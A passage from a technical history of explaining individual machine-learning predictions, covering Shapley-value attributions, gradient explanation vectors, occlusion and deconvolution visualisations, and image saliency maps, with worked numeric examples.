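Štrumbelj and Kononenko make the same objection with the expression "1 or 1". Hiding either value leaves the result certain to be 1, so both seem irrelevant. For the bank's approved applicant, the contributions are too large instead. Income and late payments get 0.5 each, a total of 1, but the applicant's output is only 0.75 above the average.

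### The Shapley value

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's solution was to consider every set of features instead of one feature at a time. They define the worth of a set S as

worth(S) = average output with the features in S fixed at this applicant's values − average output over all combinations of values

For an applicant who satisfies both of the bank's conditions, income alone is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Late payments alone are also worth 0.25, and the two together are worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The worth of no features is 0.

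The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, turns these figures into one share per feature. With n features, it is

share of feature i = Σ over all sets S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [worth(S and i) − worth(S)]

where s is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the share is the average gain from adding the feature, over every order in which one could add them. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had averaged gains in R² in the same way, but for a whole dataset.

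For the approved applicant, income gains 0.25 if it comes first and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 if it comes after late payments. The average is 0.375, and late payments get the same. These are the results for all four kinds of applicant:

| x₁ (income) | x₂ (late payments) | Output − average | One at a time: x₁, x₂ | Shapley value: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0, −0.5 | 0.125, −0.375 |
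| 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.5, 0 | −0.375, 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0, 0 | −0.125, −0.125 |

The applicant who fails on both counts now has two equal reasons for the refusal, and the shares in every row add up to that row's difference from the average.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the worth of all the features together.
- Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
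- A feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- If a game is the sum of two others, each share is the sum of the shares in those two.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko reached the formula differently, by dividing up interactions. For the approved applicant, income and late payments are each worth 0.25 on their own. The remaining 0.25 of the total of 0.75 arises only when both are present, so each feature gets half of it. In "1 or 1" the interaction is −0.25, because either value would have been enough, and each value ends up with 0.125. Averaging over orders also solves the problem with the clinic's patient, whose probability rose from 20 to 50 per cent. If each finding is either known or left out, pain at night gets 43 percentage points and good appetite gets −13.

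The four conditions determine how to divide the worth, but not how to measure it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over all combinations of feature values as if every value were equally common, so that no value counts more than another from the start. This makes the baseline an artificial population, which matters a great deal when the values aren't equally common. Suppose 90 per cent of the bank's applicants have a sufficient income, independently of their late payments. Averages based on those proportions would give the approved applicant 0.075 for income and 0.475 for late payments, instead of 0.375 each. That seems a better explanation, since nearly every applicant has a sufficient income and it is hardly why this one got a loan.

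Computing the worth of every set soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. In a 2009 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had retrained the model for every set. In 2010 they avoided both the retraining and the full enumeration by sampling. To estimate the share of feature i for an example x, their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random combination of feature values, y.
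2. Make a copy of y in which feature i and all the features before it in the order have their values from x.
3. Make another copy in which only the features before i have their values from x.
4. Run the model on both copies and record the difference in its output.

The average difference approaches the Shapley value as the number of draws increases. In the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature bring 99 per cent of the estimates to within 0.01 of the true values, regardless of the number of features. On small artificial datasets, where Štrumbelj and Kononenko could compute the exact values, around 1,000 draws gave a reasonably small error.

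They tried the method on eight kinds of model and 23 datasets, using a laptop. Most explanations took less than a minute. The main exception was a heart dataset with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour. They accepted this limit partly because few people could make sense of an explanation with hundreds of features.

The paper has solid results on speed and accuracy but less evidence that the explanations were useful. Some examples show that they reflect what a model has learned, right or wrong. For a logistic regression trained on an exclusive-or problem, which it can't learn, the contributions were close to zero. For a support vector machine that had overfitted random data, the method gave sizeable contributions to meaningless features. For a forest that predicted whether breast cancer would return, the main reason for one patient's good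 outlook was that few lymph nodes were affected. The paper reports that oncologists found this type of explanation very useful, but not how many were asked or what it was compared with.

*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing Shapley values for single predictions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, extends their method.

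### Why the methods stayed scattered

One reason Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave for a general method was that most kinds of model had their own explanation method, so a user who switched to a better model also had to learn to read a different kind of explanation. A nomogram for naive Bayes was no help in explaining a neural network. Much of the work on explaining neural networks extracted rules from them, which gave no feature scores to compare with a nomogram. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of only two earlier general methods for explaining single predictions, one by Lemaire and colleagues and one that Kononenko had helped develop.

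The work was also spread over several fields. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's review of earlier methods, which they describe as far from complete, covers machine learning well but doesn't mention Suermondt's omission costs, the balance sheets of Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones, or credit scoring. Each field also had its own terms. A statistician's "weight of evidence" was a lender's "principal reason", and was close to what a researcher studying brain shapes called a "discriminative direction". A search for one of these terms would probably have missed work that used the others.

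The choice of models may have mattered more than either. According to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, doctors were reluctant to use machine-learning models even when these were more accurate, and naive Bayes was popular in medicine largely because its decisions could be explained. Lenders had a legal reason to prefer scores they could break down into points. The people who most needed explanations therefore tended to choose models they could explain with a little arithmetic, so they had less reason to develop explanations for complex models. Many people who did use complex models did not have to explain individual predictions to a patient or applicant.

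## Baehrens and colleagues, 2010: the gradient as an explanation of one prediction

Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain the predictions of complex models. They objected that most algorithms predict well without explaining any single prediction. They wrote that feature selection takes an "ensemble view" that gives only a "coarse impression" of how useful each input is. Their paper appeared as a preprint in December 2009 and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in June 2010.

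Their first example is a set of points in a square, where the positive class fills a right-angled triangle with one vertical and one horizontal edge. A feature-selection method would correctly rate the two coordinates as equally important. But near the vertical edge, a small move up or down makes almost no difference, while a small move sideways takes a point into or out of the triangle. Near the horizontal edge it is the other way round. Both coordinates matter together only along the hypotenuse and at the corners. A score for the whole dataset can't show this, even one that averages squared slopes, because it gives each coordinate only one number.

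### The explanation vector

For a model with two classes, let p(x) be the probability it gives to the positive class at the point x. The explanation vector of an example x₀ is the gradient of p at that point:

explanation vector at x₀ = (slope of p for feature 1, slope of p for feature 2, …), measured at x₀

The linear credit score gives a simple case. Suppose the bank converts the score into a probability of repayment, with a probability of one half at the pass mark of 4:

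f = 2 × income − 3 × late payments − 4

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

By the chain rule, the slope of p for income is the slope of p with respect to f, multiplied by the slope of f for income. The slope of p with respect to f is e^(−f) ÷ (1 + e^(−f))², which equals p × (1 − p). The slopes of f are 2 and −3, so

explanation vector = p × (1 − p) × (2, −3)

| | Income | Late payments | Probability of repayment | Entry for income | Entry for late payments |
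|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| Applicant B | 5 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.005 | −0.007 |
| Average applicant | 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | −0.14 |

The entries are largest for applicant A, who is closest to the pass mark. B's are tiny because B is so far below it that a slightly better record would hardly help. But the ratio of the two entries is the same for everyone. Late payments therefore rank first even for A, who has an average number of them and scores below average only because of income. The explanation vector measures how sensitive the prediction is to each feature, whereas A is asking how much each feature contributed to it.

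*Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) makes the same objection in general terms: sensitivity analysis gives the slope of a network's output but doesn't explain the classification itself. But the slope is the more direct answer for someone who wants to know what to change, as did the chemists Baehrens and colleagues had in mind.

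The paper uses two sign conventions. With two classes, a positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability of the positive class, whatever the model predicts for the example. With three or more classes, Baehrens and colleagues take the gradient of the probability that the example does *not* belong to its predicted class, so a positive entry means that a small increase in the feature makes the prediction less likely. Under the multi-class definition, A's vector in the bank example would stay the same, because the model predicts that A won't repay. The average applicant's vector would change to (−0.09, 0.14).

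Their main experiment used a Gaussian process classifier. This is a kernel machine that computes a variance v along with its output f. The variance is small near the training examples and larger far from them. The probability is

p = Φ(z), with z = f ÷ √(1 + v)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The same chain rule gives

slope of p = φ(z) × [slope of f ÷ √(1 + v) − ½ × f × slope of v ÷ (1 + v)^(3/2)]

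where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first term in the brackets is the slope one would expect. The second arises because the probability drifts back toward 0.5 as the variance grows.

That drift can produce misleading directions. When the model assigns an example at the edge of the data to the negative class, moving it further from all the training examples raises its probability of being positive toward 0.5. Its explanation vector may therefore point away from the positive examples. Baehrens and colleagues found such vectors in a corner of the triangle example, but they were too short to see in the plot. They conclude that the problem doesn't prevent anyone from finding the most influential features. This is more reassuring for a picture of the whole square than for a person whose data lie in that corner, because the short vector is that person's only explanation.

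### Classifiers that output only labels

Many classifiers don't output a probability whose gradient could be computed. A support vector machine, for example, outputs a number whose sign determines the class. With a radial basis kernel, the kernel part of this number approaches zero far from the data. Suppose there is one feature, with a negative cluster on the left and a positive one on the right. To the left of the negative cluster, the output rises further left, so its gradient points away from the positive cluster. In 1999, Platt had proposed converting the output into a probability with an S-shaped curve, but this changes only the gradient's length, so it would still point the wrong way there.

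Baehrens and colleagues therefore ignored the output and used only the labels. Their method builds a second classifier that imitates the first:

1. Run the original classifier on a set of examples and record the label it gives each one.
2. Centre a bell-shaped weight, called a Parzen window, on each example. At distance d from the example, the weight is proportional to exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²).
3. At any point, estimate the probability of a class as that class's share of the total weight there.
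4. Choose the width σ for which the imitation disagrees with the original classifier least often.
5. For the example in question, take the gradient of the estimated probability that it does not have the label the original classifier gave it.

The paper gives the result as a long fraction, which one can rearrange into

explanation vector = P(same) × P(other) × (mean of the other class − mean of the same class) ÷ σ²

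"Same" refers to examples with the same label as the one being explained. Both means use the Parzen weights, so nearby examples count most. The vector points from the weighted mean of the examples with the same label to the weighted mean of those with a different label.

Suppose a bank has rejected applicants with incomes of 2 and 3 and approved one with an income of 5. For the applicant with an income of 3, and σ = 1, the weights are 0.607, 1 and 0.135. The estimated probability of approval is 0.135 ÷ 1.742 = 0.078. The weighted mean income is 2.62 for the rejected applicants and 5 for the approved one, so the slope is 0.922 × 0.078 × 2.38 = 0.17. The slope is positive, so more income would make approval more likely, which is a sensible explanation. The calculation doesn't require access to the inside of the bank's model.

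That independence from the model is also a weakness. Baehrens and colleagues point out that two classifiers that agree on every label get exactly the same explanations. Suppose one bank decides by income alone and another by savings alone, and that everyone in the data with a high income also has large savings. The banks would make the same decisions, and both would appear to use income and savings. Running the two models on invented applicants with high incomes and no savings would show the difference. Baehrens and colleagues note that one can label any amount of extra data in this way, but in their experiments they placed the windows on the training points.

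### Flowers and handwritten digits

Two small experiments tested the imitation. The first used Fisher's 1936 Iris data, which records four features, the length and width of the petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts around the petals), for 150 flowers of three species. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. Baehrens and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies each flower by the classes of the four most similar flowers in the training set. The classifier's output changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. It misclassified 3 of the 100 training flowers and 4 of the 50 test flowers.

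The explanation vectors showed that petals mattered more than sepals, but in opposite directions for the two species other than *Iris versicolor*. The classifier distinguished *Iris setosa* from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones. The task put both species in the same class, so the signed slopes would partly cancel if averaged over that class. The example clearly illustrates what explaining single cases adds, although a plot of the three species' petal sizes would show the same thing.

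The second experiment used scanned twos and eights of 16 × 16 pixels. Each digit therefore had 256 features, which made the results harder to check by plotting the data. A support vector machine trained on 47 twos and 53 eights made no mistakes on them and misclassified 5 per cent of 100 test digits. The imitation gave a different label from the support vector machine for only 2 per cent of the test digits.

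Baehrens and colleagues displayed each explanation vector as an image, then changed the digit in equal steps along that vector without recomputing the direction. Several twos became eights as the missing lines filled in, while others also had to lose existing lines. One "two" was really a dash included in the dataset by mistake, and its vector showed what to add and remove. The eights often failed to turn into twos. Baehrens and colleagues thought this was because the eights lay deep among other eights. The vectors were less distinct on the test digits than on the training digits.

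Baehrens and colleagues judge these images by eye and don't measure how faithful they are. The 2 per cent disagreement doesn't measure this either, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every digit and still respond differently when a pixel changes. The rearranged formula also shows that very wide windows give almost all examples the same weight, so every image of a two gets nearly the same direction, from the average two to the average eight. Such a picture can look convincing but contain little information about the particular digit.

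### Mutagenic compounds

The main experiment used a Gaussian process, which gives a probability directly, so no second model had to imitate it. The task was to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, which would normally rule it out as a drug. The labels came from the Ames test. According to TU Berlin's *Data Set Characteristics Version 2*, laboratories expose *Salmonella* bacteria to the compound. These bacteria can't grow without the nutrient histidine, but if the compound causes mutations, some of them regain the ability to do so and form colonies. The test also uses a mixture of mammalian enzymes, because many substances become harmful only after the body has processed them.

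Hansen, Mika and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the explanation paper, had published the data in *Benchmark Data Set for in Silico Prediction of Ames Mutagenicity* (2009). Of the 6,512 compounds, 3,503 were mutagenic. Baehrens and colleagues trained the model on the 142 substructure counts of 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and computed an explanation vector for each of the remaining 4,512. The area under the curve was 0.84, so a randomly chosen mutagenic compound had an 84 per cent chance of getting a higher predicted probability of mutagenicity than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one.

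In 2005, Kazius, McGuire and Bursi published a list of toxicophores, which are substructures that tend to make a compound mutagenic, and of detoxifying substructures, which counteract them. The features included ten of the toxicophores and five of the detoxifying substructures, so Baehrens and colleagues could compare the signs of the slopes with this list. Nine of the ten toxicophores mostly had positive slopes, and all five detoxifying substructures mostly had negative ones.

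They then asked whether someone without the list could have discovered these substructures. For each of the 142 features they averaged the signed slopes over all the test compounds, and ranked the features from the most positive average to the most negative:

| | Mean rank | Best possible mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nine toxicophores | 19 | 5 |
| Five detoxifying substructures | 138 | 140 |

A random order would give a mean rank of about 72. The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds contain it, and the training set included too few of them for the model to learn its effect. The general results held for ten other random divisions of the data.

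The ranking is a dataset-level importance score, built by averaging per-example attributions. The paper criticised the ensemble view but used it for its strongest evidence, because averaging was the only way to compare thousands of explanations with a list that applies to compounds in general. Averaging works here because most of the slopes for a given substructure have the same sign, so they don't cancel as they did in the XOR example. But the test supports the explanations only on average and doesn't check whether the vector for any particular compound is right.

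Baehrens and colleagues also don't compare their results with those of an ordinary dataset-level method. Ranking the substructures by their correlation with the test results might have recovered much of the same list. The slopes describe very small changes, whereas a chemist can only add or remove a whole substructure. They write that adding a toxicophore will raise the predicted probability, but they don't report adding one and running the model again.

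### Steroids

The more interesting result concerns compounds that don't follow the general pattern. Steroids, which include many hormones, are natural substances with a core of four connected carbon rings. Drug companies have used them as starting points for contraceptives and other drugs. Some steroids contain an epoxide, a known toxicophore. One example is 6,7-epoxy-cyproterone acetate, a possible breakdown product of a hormone drug. Lang and Reimann (1993) included it in a series of Ames tests in *Studies for a genotoxic potential of some endogenous and exogenous sex steroids*.

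Among the compounds with an epoxide, almost all the non-steroids had a positive slope for it, while almost all the steroids had a slope just below zero. To check that this difference didn't arise just from splitting the compounds into groups, Baehrens and colleagues also compared a random selection of compounds with the rest. A standard statistical test found a clear difference between steroids and other compounds (p = 0.00 after rounding) but not between the random groups (p = 0.12).

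The model had picked up a real exception. Glatt, Jung and Oesch had reported in 1983 that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic. Nobody had given the model this fact, and it didn't show in the overall ranking because there were too few steroids to change the average. A chemist who relied on that ranking while working on a steroid might remove an epoxide without making the compound any safer.

For another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, the slopes also seemed smaller in steroids, though the difference was less clear. As far as Baehrens and colleagues knew, no one had described this in the pharmaceutical literature. Confirming this hypothesis about chemistry would take laboratory tests.

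The steroid result shows that one average can be wrong for a whole class of compounds, but it is a comparison of two groups. The explanation vector of one steroid would show a slope near zero for epoxide, but not whether this has anything to do with being a steroid. Someone had to think of comparing steroids with the other compounds. Baehrens and colleagues had balanced steroids between the training and test sets, so they were probably interested in them from the start.

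### Zero slopes, outliers and window widths

An explanation vector can be zero for an example that the model classifies very confidently. In the paper's illustration, three clusters lie in a horizontal row, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at a maximum, so all the slopes are zero, even though horizontal position alone determines the class.

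Baehrens and colleagues suggest looking at the second derivatives in such cases, which measure how sharply the probability curves in each direction. Here it curves only along the horizontal direction. This identifies the right feature but not a sign, because moving either left or right leads out of the cluster. If the probability is completely flat around the example, the second derivatives are also zero and the method gives no explanation.

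Wider Parzen windows can help in flat regions, but they make the imitation less accurate. In the paper's appendix, Baehrens and colleagues test three widths on a support vector machine with two features. The width that best reproduced the labels, 0.00069, gave useful vectors at the boundary between the classes and zero vectors everywhere else. A width of 0.1 gave vectors that pointed toward the boundary from further away. With a width of 1, the vectors had only two directions, and some pointed the wrong way. The rearranged formula explains why there were two, since it gives each class one direction, from its own mean to the other class's mean.

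Baehrens and colleagues recommend the middle width as more useful in practice. That is probably right, but the user then has to decide how much accuracy to give up, instead of leaving the choice of σ to the procedure. A person whose case lies far from the boundary could get no explanation, a reasonable one or a wrong one, depending on σ, which isn't part of the original classifier.

Outliers cause a different problem. A single mislabelled training example can put a bump in the model, which changes the nearby slopes more than the nearby predictions. Baehrens and colleagues argue that the vector describes the model correctly in such places, and that the model itself is wrong. They propose replacing each example's vector with the average vector of all the examples in a small box around it. This loses some of the detail that explaining single cases was meant to provide, but far less than averaging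 over the whole dataset would.

### The claim about decision trees

Baehrens and colleagues write in their abstract that decision trees were the only existing method able to explain individual predictions. But in their related work section they describe several others, including Suermondt's omission costs, the methods of Robnik-Šikonja, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and Lemaire and Féraud's method, which works "on an instance by instance basis".

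The claim is worded slightly differently in the introduction, which suggests that it may have been about classifiers with built-in explanations. That version is easier to defend, but naive Bayes would still be a counterexample. Both versions are too strong, and readers who saw only the abstract would have got a false idea of the earlier work.

In the related-work section, Baehrens and colleagues make a narrower claim about what was new. The gradient works with continuous features directly, while some earlier methods had to divide them into ranges. It also allows changes in any weighted combination of features, while other earlier methods changed one feature at a time or left out a set of them.

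The advantage in directions is limited, because each entry of a gradient still describes a change in one feature with the others held fixed. Take a smooth version of the bank example, p = x₁ × x₂, which requires both a sufficient income and no late payments. The slopes for x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁, respectively. An applicant who meets neither requirement has x₁ = x₂ = 0 and gets an explanation vector of zero, just as with the one-at-a-time method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The second derivatives do show that raising both features together would help.

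The paper nevertheless became a standard reference, with at least 865 citations in Scopus. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists it as the source for "sensitivity analysis", although Zurada had computed sensitivities for single examples in 1994. Researchers also returned to Gaussian processes, the paper's main type of model. *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models* (Seitz, 2022) returns to gradients because the slope of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) derives attributions for regression with a measure of their uncertainty. The explanation vectors of 2010 had no such measure, so a chemist couldn't tell which slopes were well supported.

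Baehrens and colleagues wrote that their procedure could explain any classifier, but they tested it on nearest neighbours, support vector machines and Gaussian processes, and not on neural networks. Their largest inputs had 256 features. A neural network that outputs class probabilities doesn't need Parzen windows, because backpropagation gives its gradient directly. A 2013 paper that cites their work presented such gradients for image classifiers applied to photographs.

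## Saliency maps for image classifiers, 2013

Baehrens and colleagues explained predictions for images of digits, which had 256 inputs each. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528, because every pixel has three colour values. From 2012, the most accurate image classifiers took these values directly as input instead of hand-designed features.

### What the 2012 ImageNet result changed

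The organisers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ran an annual competition in which programs trained on more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes and then had five guesses at the class of each new one. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the kind of network that won in 2012, which had 60 million adjustable parameters. The winning team's error rate was 16.4 per cent using only the supplied training data and 15.3 per cent with extra data, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best entry from any other team (ImageNet, 2012).

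Most of the other teams designed their features by hand. A group at Oxford, for example, described each photograph by two lists of about 135,000 numbers each, one for its local patterns and one for its colours, and trained linear classifiers on both lists together. Each position in a list held the same statistic for every photograph and had one weight per class, so the methods of the previous decades could have been used to rank the features.

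The winning network started from raw pixels and learned its own features. Each of its convolutional layers slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image and records how strongly each spot matches. A rectified unit, max(0, x), then replaces negative values with zero. Some layers also keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called max pooling. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and the last layers turn the result into one score per class. A year later, most of the classification entries in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) were convolutional networks.

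Ranking pixels over a whole dataset of photographs isn't a useful way to explain a convolutional network's predictions, because the photographs aren't aligned. The network's weights don't help much either, because a filter applies the same weights at every position, so no pixel has a weight of its own. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, note that researchers often displayed the filters of the first layer, which act directly on pixels, but had few ways to interpret the higher layers.

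Researchers could still compute the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input. In their slides for the 2012 competition, Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that a neural network "computes a differentiable function of its input". Researchers had already used such gradients to make pictures, but not to explain predictions.

### Images that excite a unit

One way to find out what a unit inside a network responds to is to look up the images that excite it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, saw several difficulties with this. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and it may not be obvious which part of an image excites the unit. They therefore constructed an image instead:

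best image for a unit = the image, among all those of a fixed size, that gives the unit its highest activation

"Size" here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without this limit, multiplying an image by ten could increase a first-layer unit's activation tenfold, so no image would maximize it.

The search starts from random noise. It computes the slope of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel, moves the image a step in the direction that increases the activation, rescales it to the average size of the training images, and repeats until the activation stops rising. This resembles training, except that the image changes while the weights stay fixed. For a first-layer unit, the result is proportional to the unit's own weights, so the method extends pictures of first-layer filters to higher layers.

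Erhan and colleagues tried this "activation maximization" on networks with three hidden layers, which they had trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran each search from nine random starting images. They were surprised that most of the nine runs led to roughly the same pattern, because such a search can easily get stuck in different places.

Zeiler and Fergus object that the method needs a carefully chosen starting image, and that a single best image doesn't show how much the pattern can vary before the unit stops responding. The nine starting images are some evidence against the first objection, at least for small networks. They don't address the second, because a unit that responds to dogs' faces from any angle would still get one picture.

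The method computes a gradient for one image at every step, but only to find the next image. The final image describes a unit and does not explain any prediction. The method has nevertheless remained in use. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, traces to it the DeepDream images, which were made by maximising all the units of a layer at once. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses nearly the same formula.

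### Contributions traced back to pixels

The best-known explanations of single photographs date from the end of 2013, but there was at least one earlier method for a network with several layers. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting individual classifications of hierarchical networks*, presented it in Singapore that April. They knew the work of Baehrens and colleagues and rejected the gradient because of a simple example:

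f = 2 × x₁ + 2 × x₂

The inputs (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both give an output of 4, and the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are both 2 in each case. But the first output is positive because of x₁, which contributes 6 while x₂ contributes −2, and the second is positive because of x₂. Landecker and colleagues wanted to find these contributions rather than the slopes.

Their network's four layers alternated between comparing parts of the image with stored patterns and taking the maximum over neighbouring positions. A linear support vector machine then classified the resulting features. To explain a prediction, they multiplied each final feature by its weight, as in any linear model, and passed these contributions down one layer at a time. A unit that takes a maximum passes its whole contribution to its largest input, while a unit that makes a comparison passes larger shares to inputs closer to the stored pattern.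 The shares at each unit add up to 1, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. The rule for comparisons is a convention, like the equal split of an interaction, and another rule would give a different saliency map.

Landecker and colleagues trained the system to distinguish photographs of chairs from photographs of Dalmatians, and it classified 94 per cent of the test images correctly on average. They looked at the explanations for 60 test images and judged that 5 correct answers rested more on the background than on the chair or dog. They call this inspection subjective, but it raises a doubt that the accuracy figure could not. They asked whether good results on this popular dataset reflected recognition of objects or of typical backgrounds.

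This was a per-image explanation of a multi-layer image classifier, eight months before the saliency maps of December 2013. However, the network was of an older type, in which the stored patterns were random samples from the training images and only the final linear classifier learned from the labels.

### Deconvolution and the grey square

Zeiler and Fergus worked with networks like the 2012 winner. Their main method, which they adapted from Zeiler's earlier "deconvolutional network", takes one activation inside the network and works back to the pixels that caused it:

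1. Run the network on an image, choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling by putting each value back where the maximum came from. The network has to record these positions on the way up.
3. Replace negative values with zero.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which spreads each value over the inputs that the filter had combined.
5. Do the same for every lower layer, down to the pixels.

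Each reconstruction comes from one image, but Zeiler and Fergus used the reconstructions to describe features in general. For each feature, they showed reconstructions from the nine places in the validation images where it responded most strongly. Features in the second layer responded to corners and edges, some in the fourth to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects. The reconstructions showed that one feature responded to the grass behind the objects, although its nine photographs had seemed to have nothing in common.

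Zeiler and Fergus made their visualisations partly to help them build better classifiers. Reconstructions from the 2012 network showed that its first layer had few filters for patterns of medium fineness, and that its second layer had artefacts because the first moved its filters four pixels at a time. They made the first-layer filters smaller and moved them two pixels at a time. The error of a single network on the validation images fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent, though the new network also had more connections in its middle layers, which may explain some of the improvement. Combining six networks reduced the test error to 14.8 per cent. According to ImageNet, Clarifai, which Zeiler represented, had the best classification result of 2013, with an error of 11.2 per cent. Zeiler reported using the visualisations to choose its architecture.

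Their other method explains a prediction more directly. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class, and repeated this with the square at positions across the whole image. The resulting map shows how much that probability falls when each part is hidden. The method needs no gradient, but it needs a new prediction for every position of the square, so a 25 × 25 grid takes 625 predictions.

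Zeiler and Fergus show three examples. They also compare the part of the image that the strongest feature of the top convolutional layer responds to with the part that the classifier is most sensitive to:

| Photograph | Strongest feature responds to | Classifier is most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car | Text on the car | The wheel |
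| Several objects, including a dog | Faces | The dog |

The last two rows show that the strongest feature inside the network may not explain a prediction, since the classifier combines many features. An occlusion test can link a class to a specific part of an image. In the first photograph, when the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the network's most probable class changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball".

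Zeiler and Fergus conclude from these examples that the network locates objects and doesn't rely only on their surroundings. This is convincing for the three photographs, but they are too few to show how often it holds. The method resembles Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's, with a patch of pixels as the feature and grey as its replacement, and it has the same weakness. If a photograph shows two pomeranians, hiding either one may change nothing, and the map could make both look unimportant.

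In a smaller experiment, Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. They measured how often masking changed the network's features in different directions from one photograph to another. In the fifth layer, the disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses and 0.107 for random parts, so the network responded to a missing eye in a fairly consistent way wherever the eye was. By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared. The result is tentative because there were only five dogs, but it suggests that the network had partly aligned the photographs in its internal features, although its inputs were not aligned.

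### The saliency map

The method that gave image saliency maps their usual form appeared in December 2013. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of one photograph by their influence on the score for one class. They start from a linear model:

score for class c = w₁ × pixel 1 + w₂ × pixel 2 + … + b

Here, they write, the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A convolutional network isn't linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

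score for class c at image I ≈ w · I + b, where w = gradient of the score at I₀

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which is like replacing a curve with its tangent. Each photograph gets its own linear model, whose weights are used as the importance of its pixels.

A score with two inputs and two rectified units shows how the weights change from image to image:

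S = 3 × max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − 2)

| | Image (2, 1) | Image (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 1, so the first unit is on | −2, so the first unit is off |
| x₂ − 2 | −1, so the second unit is off | 1, so the second unit is on |
| Score | 3 | 1 |
| Linear model near the image | 3x₁ − 3x₂ | x₂ − 2 |
| Gradient | (3, −3) | (0, 1) |
| Saliency | 3 and 3 | 0 and 1 |

Backpropagation computes these gradients by working back from the score to the inputs. At (2, 1), the first unit is on, and its output weight of 3 gives gradients of 3 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. The second unit is off and contributes nothing. At (1, 3), the second unit is on and the first is off. Averaging the two saliency maps would give 1.5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which matches neither image's map.

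The zero gradient for x₁ at (1, 3) describes only small changes. Raising x₁ from 1 to 4 would turn on the first unit and increase the score from 1 to 4. If both units are off, the gradient is zero for both inputs, a problem that later methods tried to solve.

To turn the gradient into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues discard the signs and keep one number for each pixel:

saliency of a pixel = largest absolute slope among its red, green and blue values

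If a pixel's slopes are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.5, the largest absolute value. A viewer can't tell from the map which colour mattered, or whether more of it would raise or lower the score. Each displayed map is the average of the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

Computing a saliency map for one class takes a single backward pass through the network, however many pixels the photograph has. Changing one input value at a time and rerunning the network would take 150,528 extra predictions for a 224 × 224 photograph. The method also needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier.

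The method starts from a linear model, yet a truly linear classifier would give every photograph the same saliency map. The map would be the same for Landecker's two inputs, (3, −1) and (−1, 3). A saliency map measures sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues describe it as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and they expect these pixels to lie on the object.

### Finding objects without box labels

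They tested this expectation in the 2013 ImageNet localisation task, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. For each of the five classes with the highest scores, their procedure went as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map for the class.
2. Treat the most salient 5 per cent of the pixels as part of the object and the least salient 30 per cent as background, and model the colours of each group.
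3. Use a standard segmentation program, GraphCut, to divide the whole photograph into object and background with the help of those colours.
4. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw a box around it.

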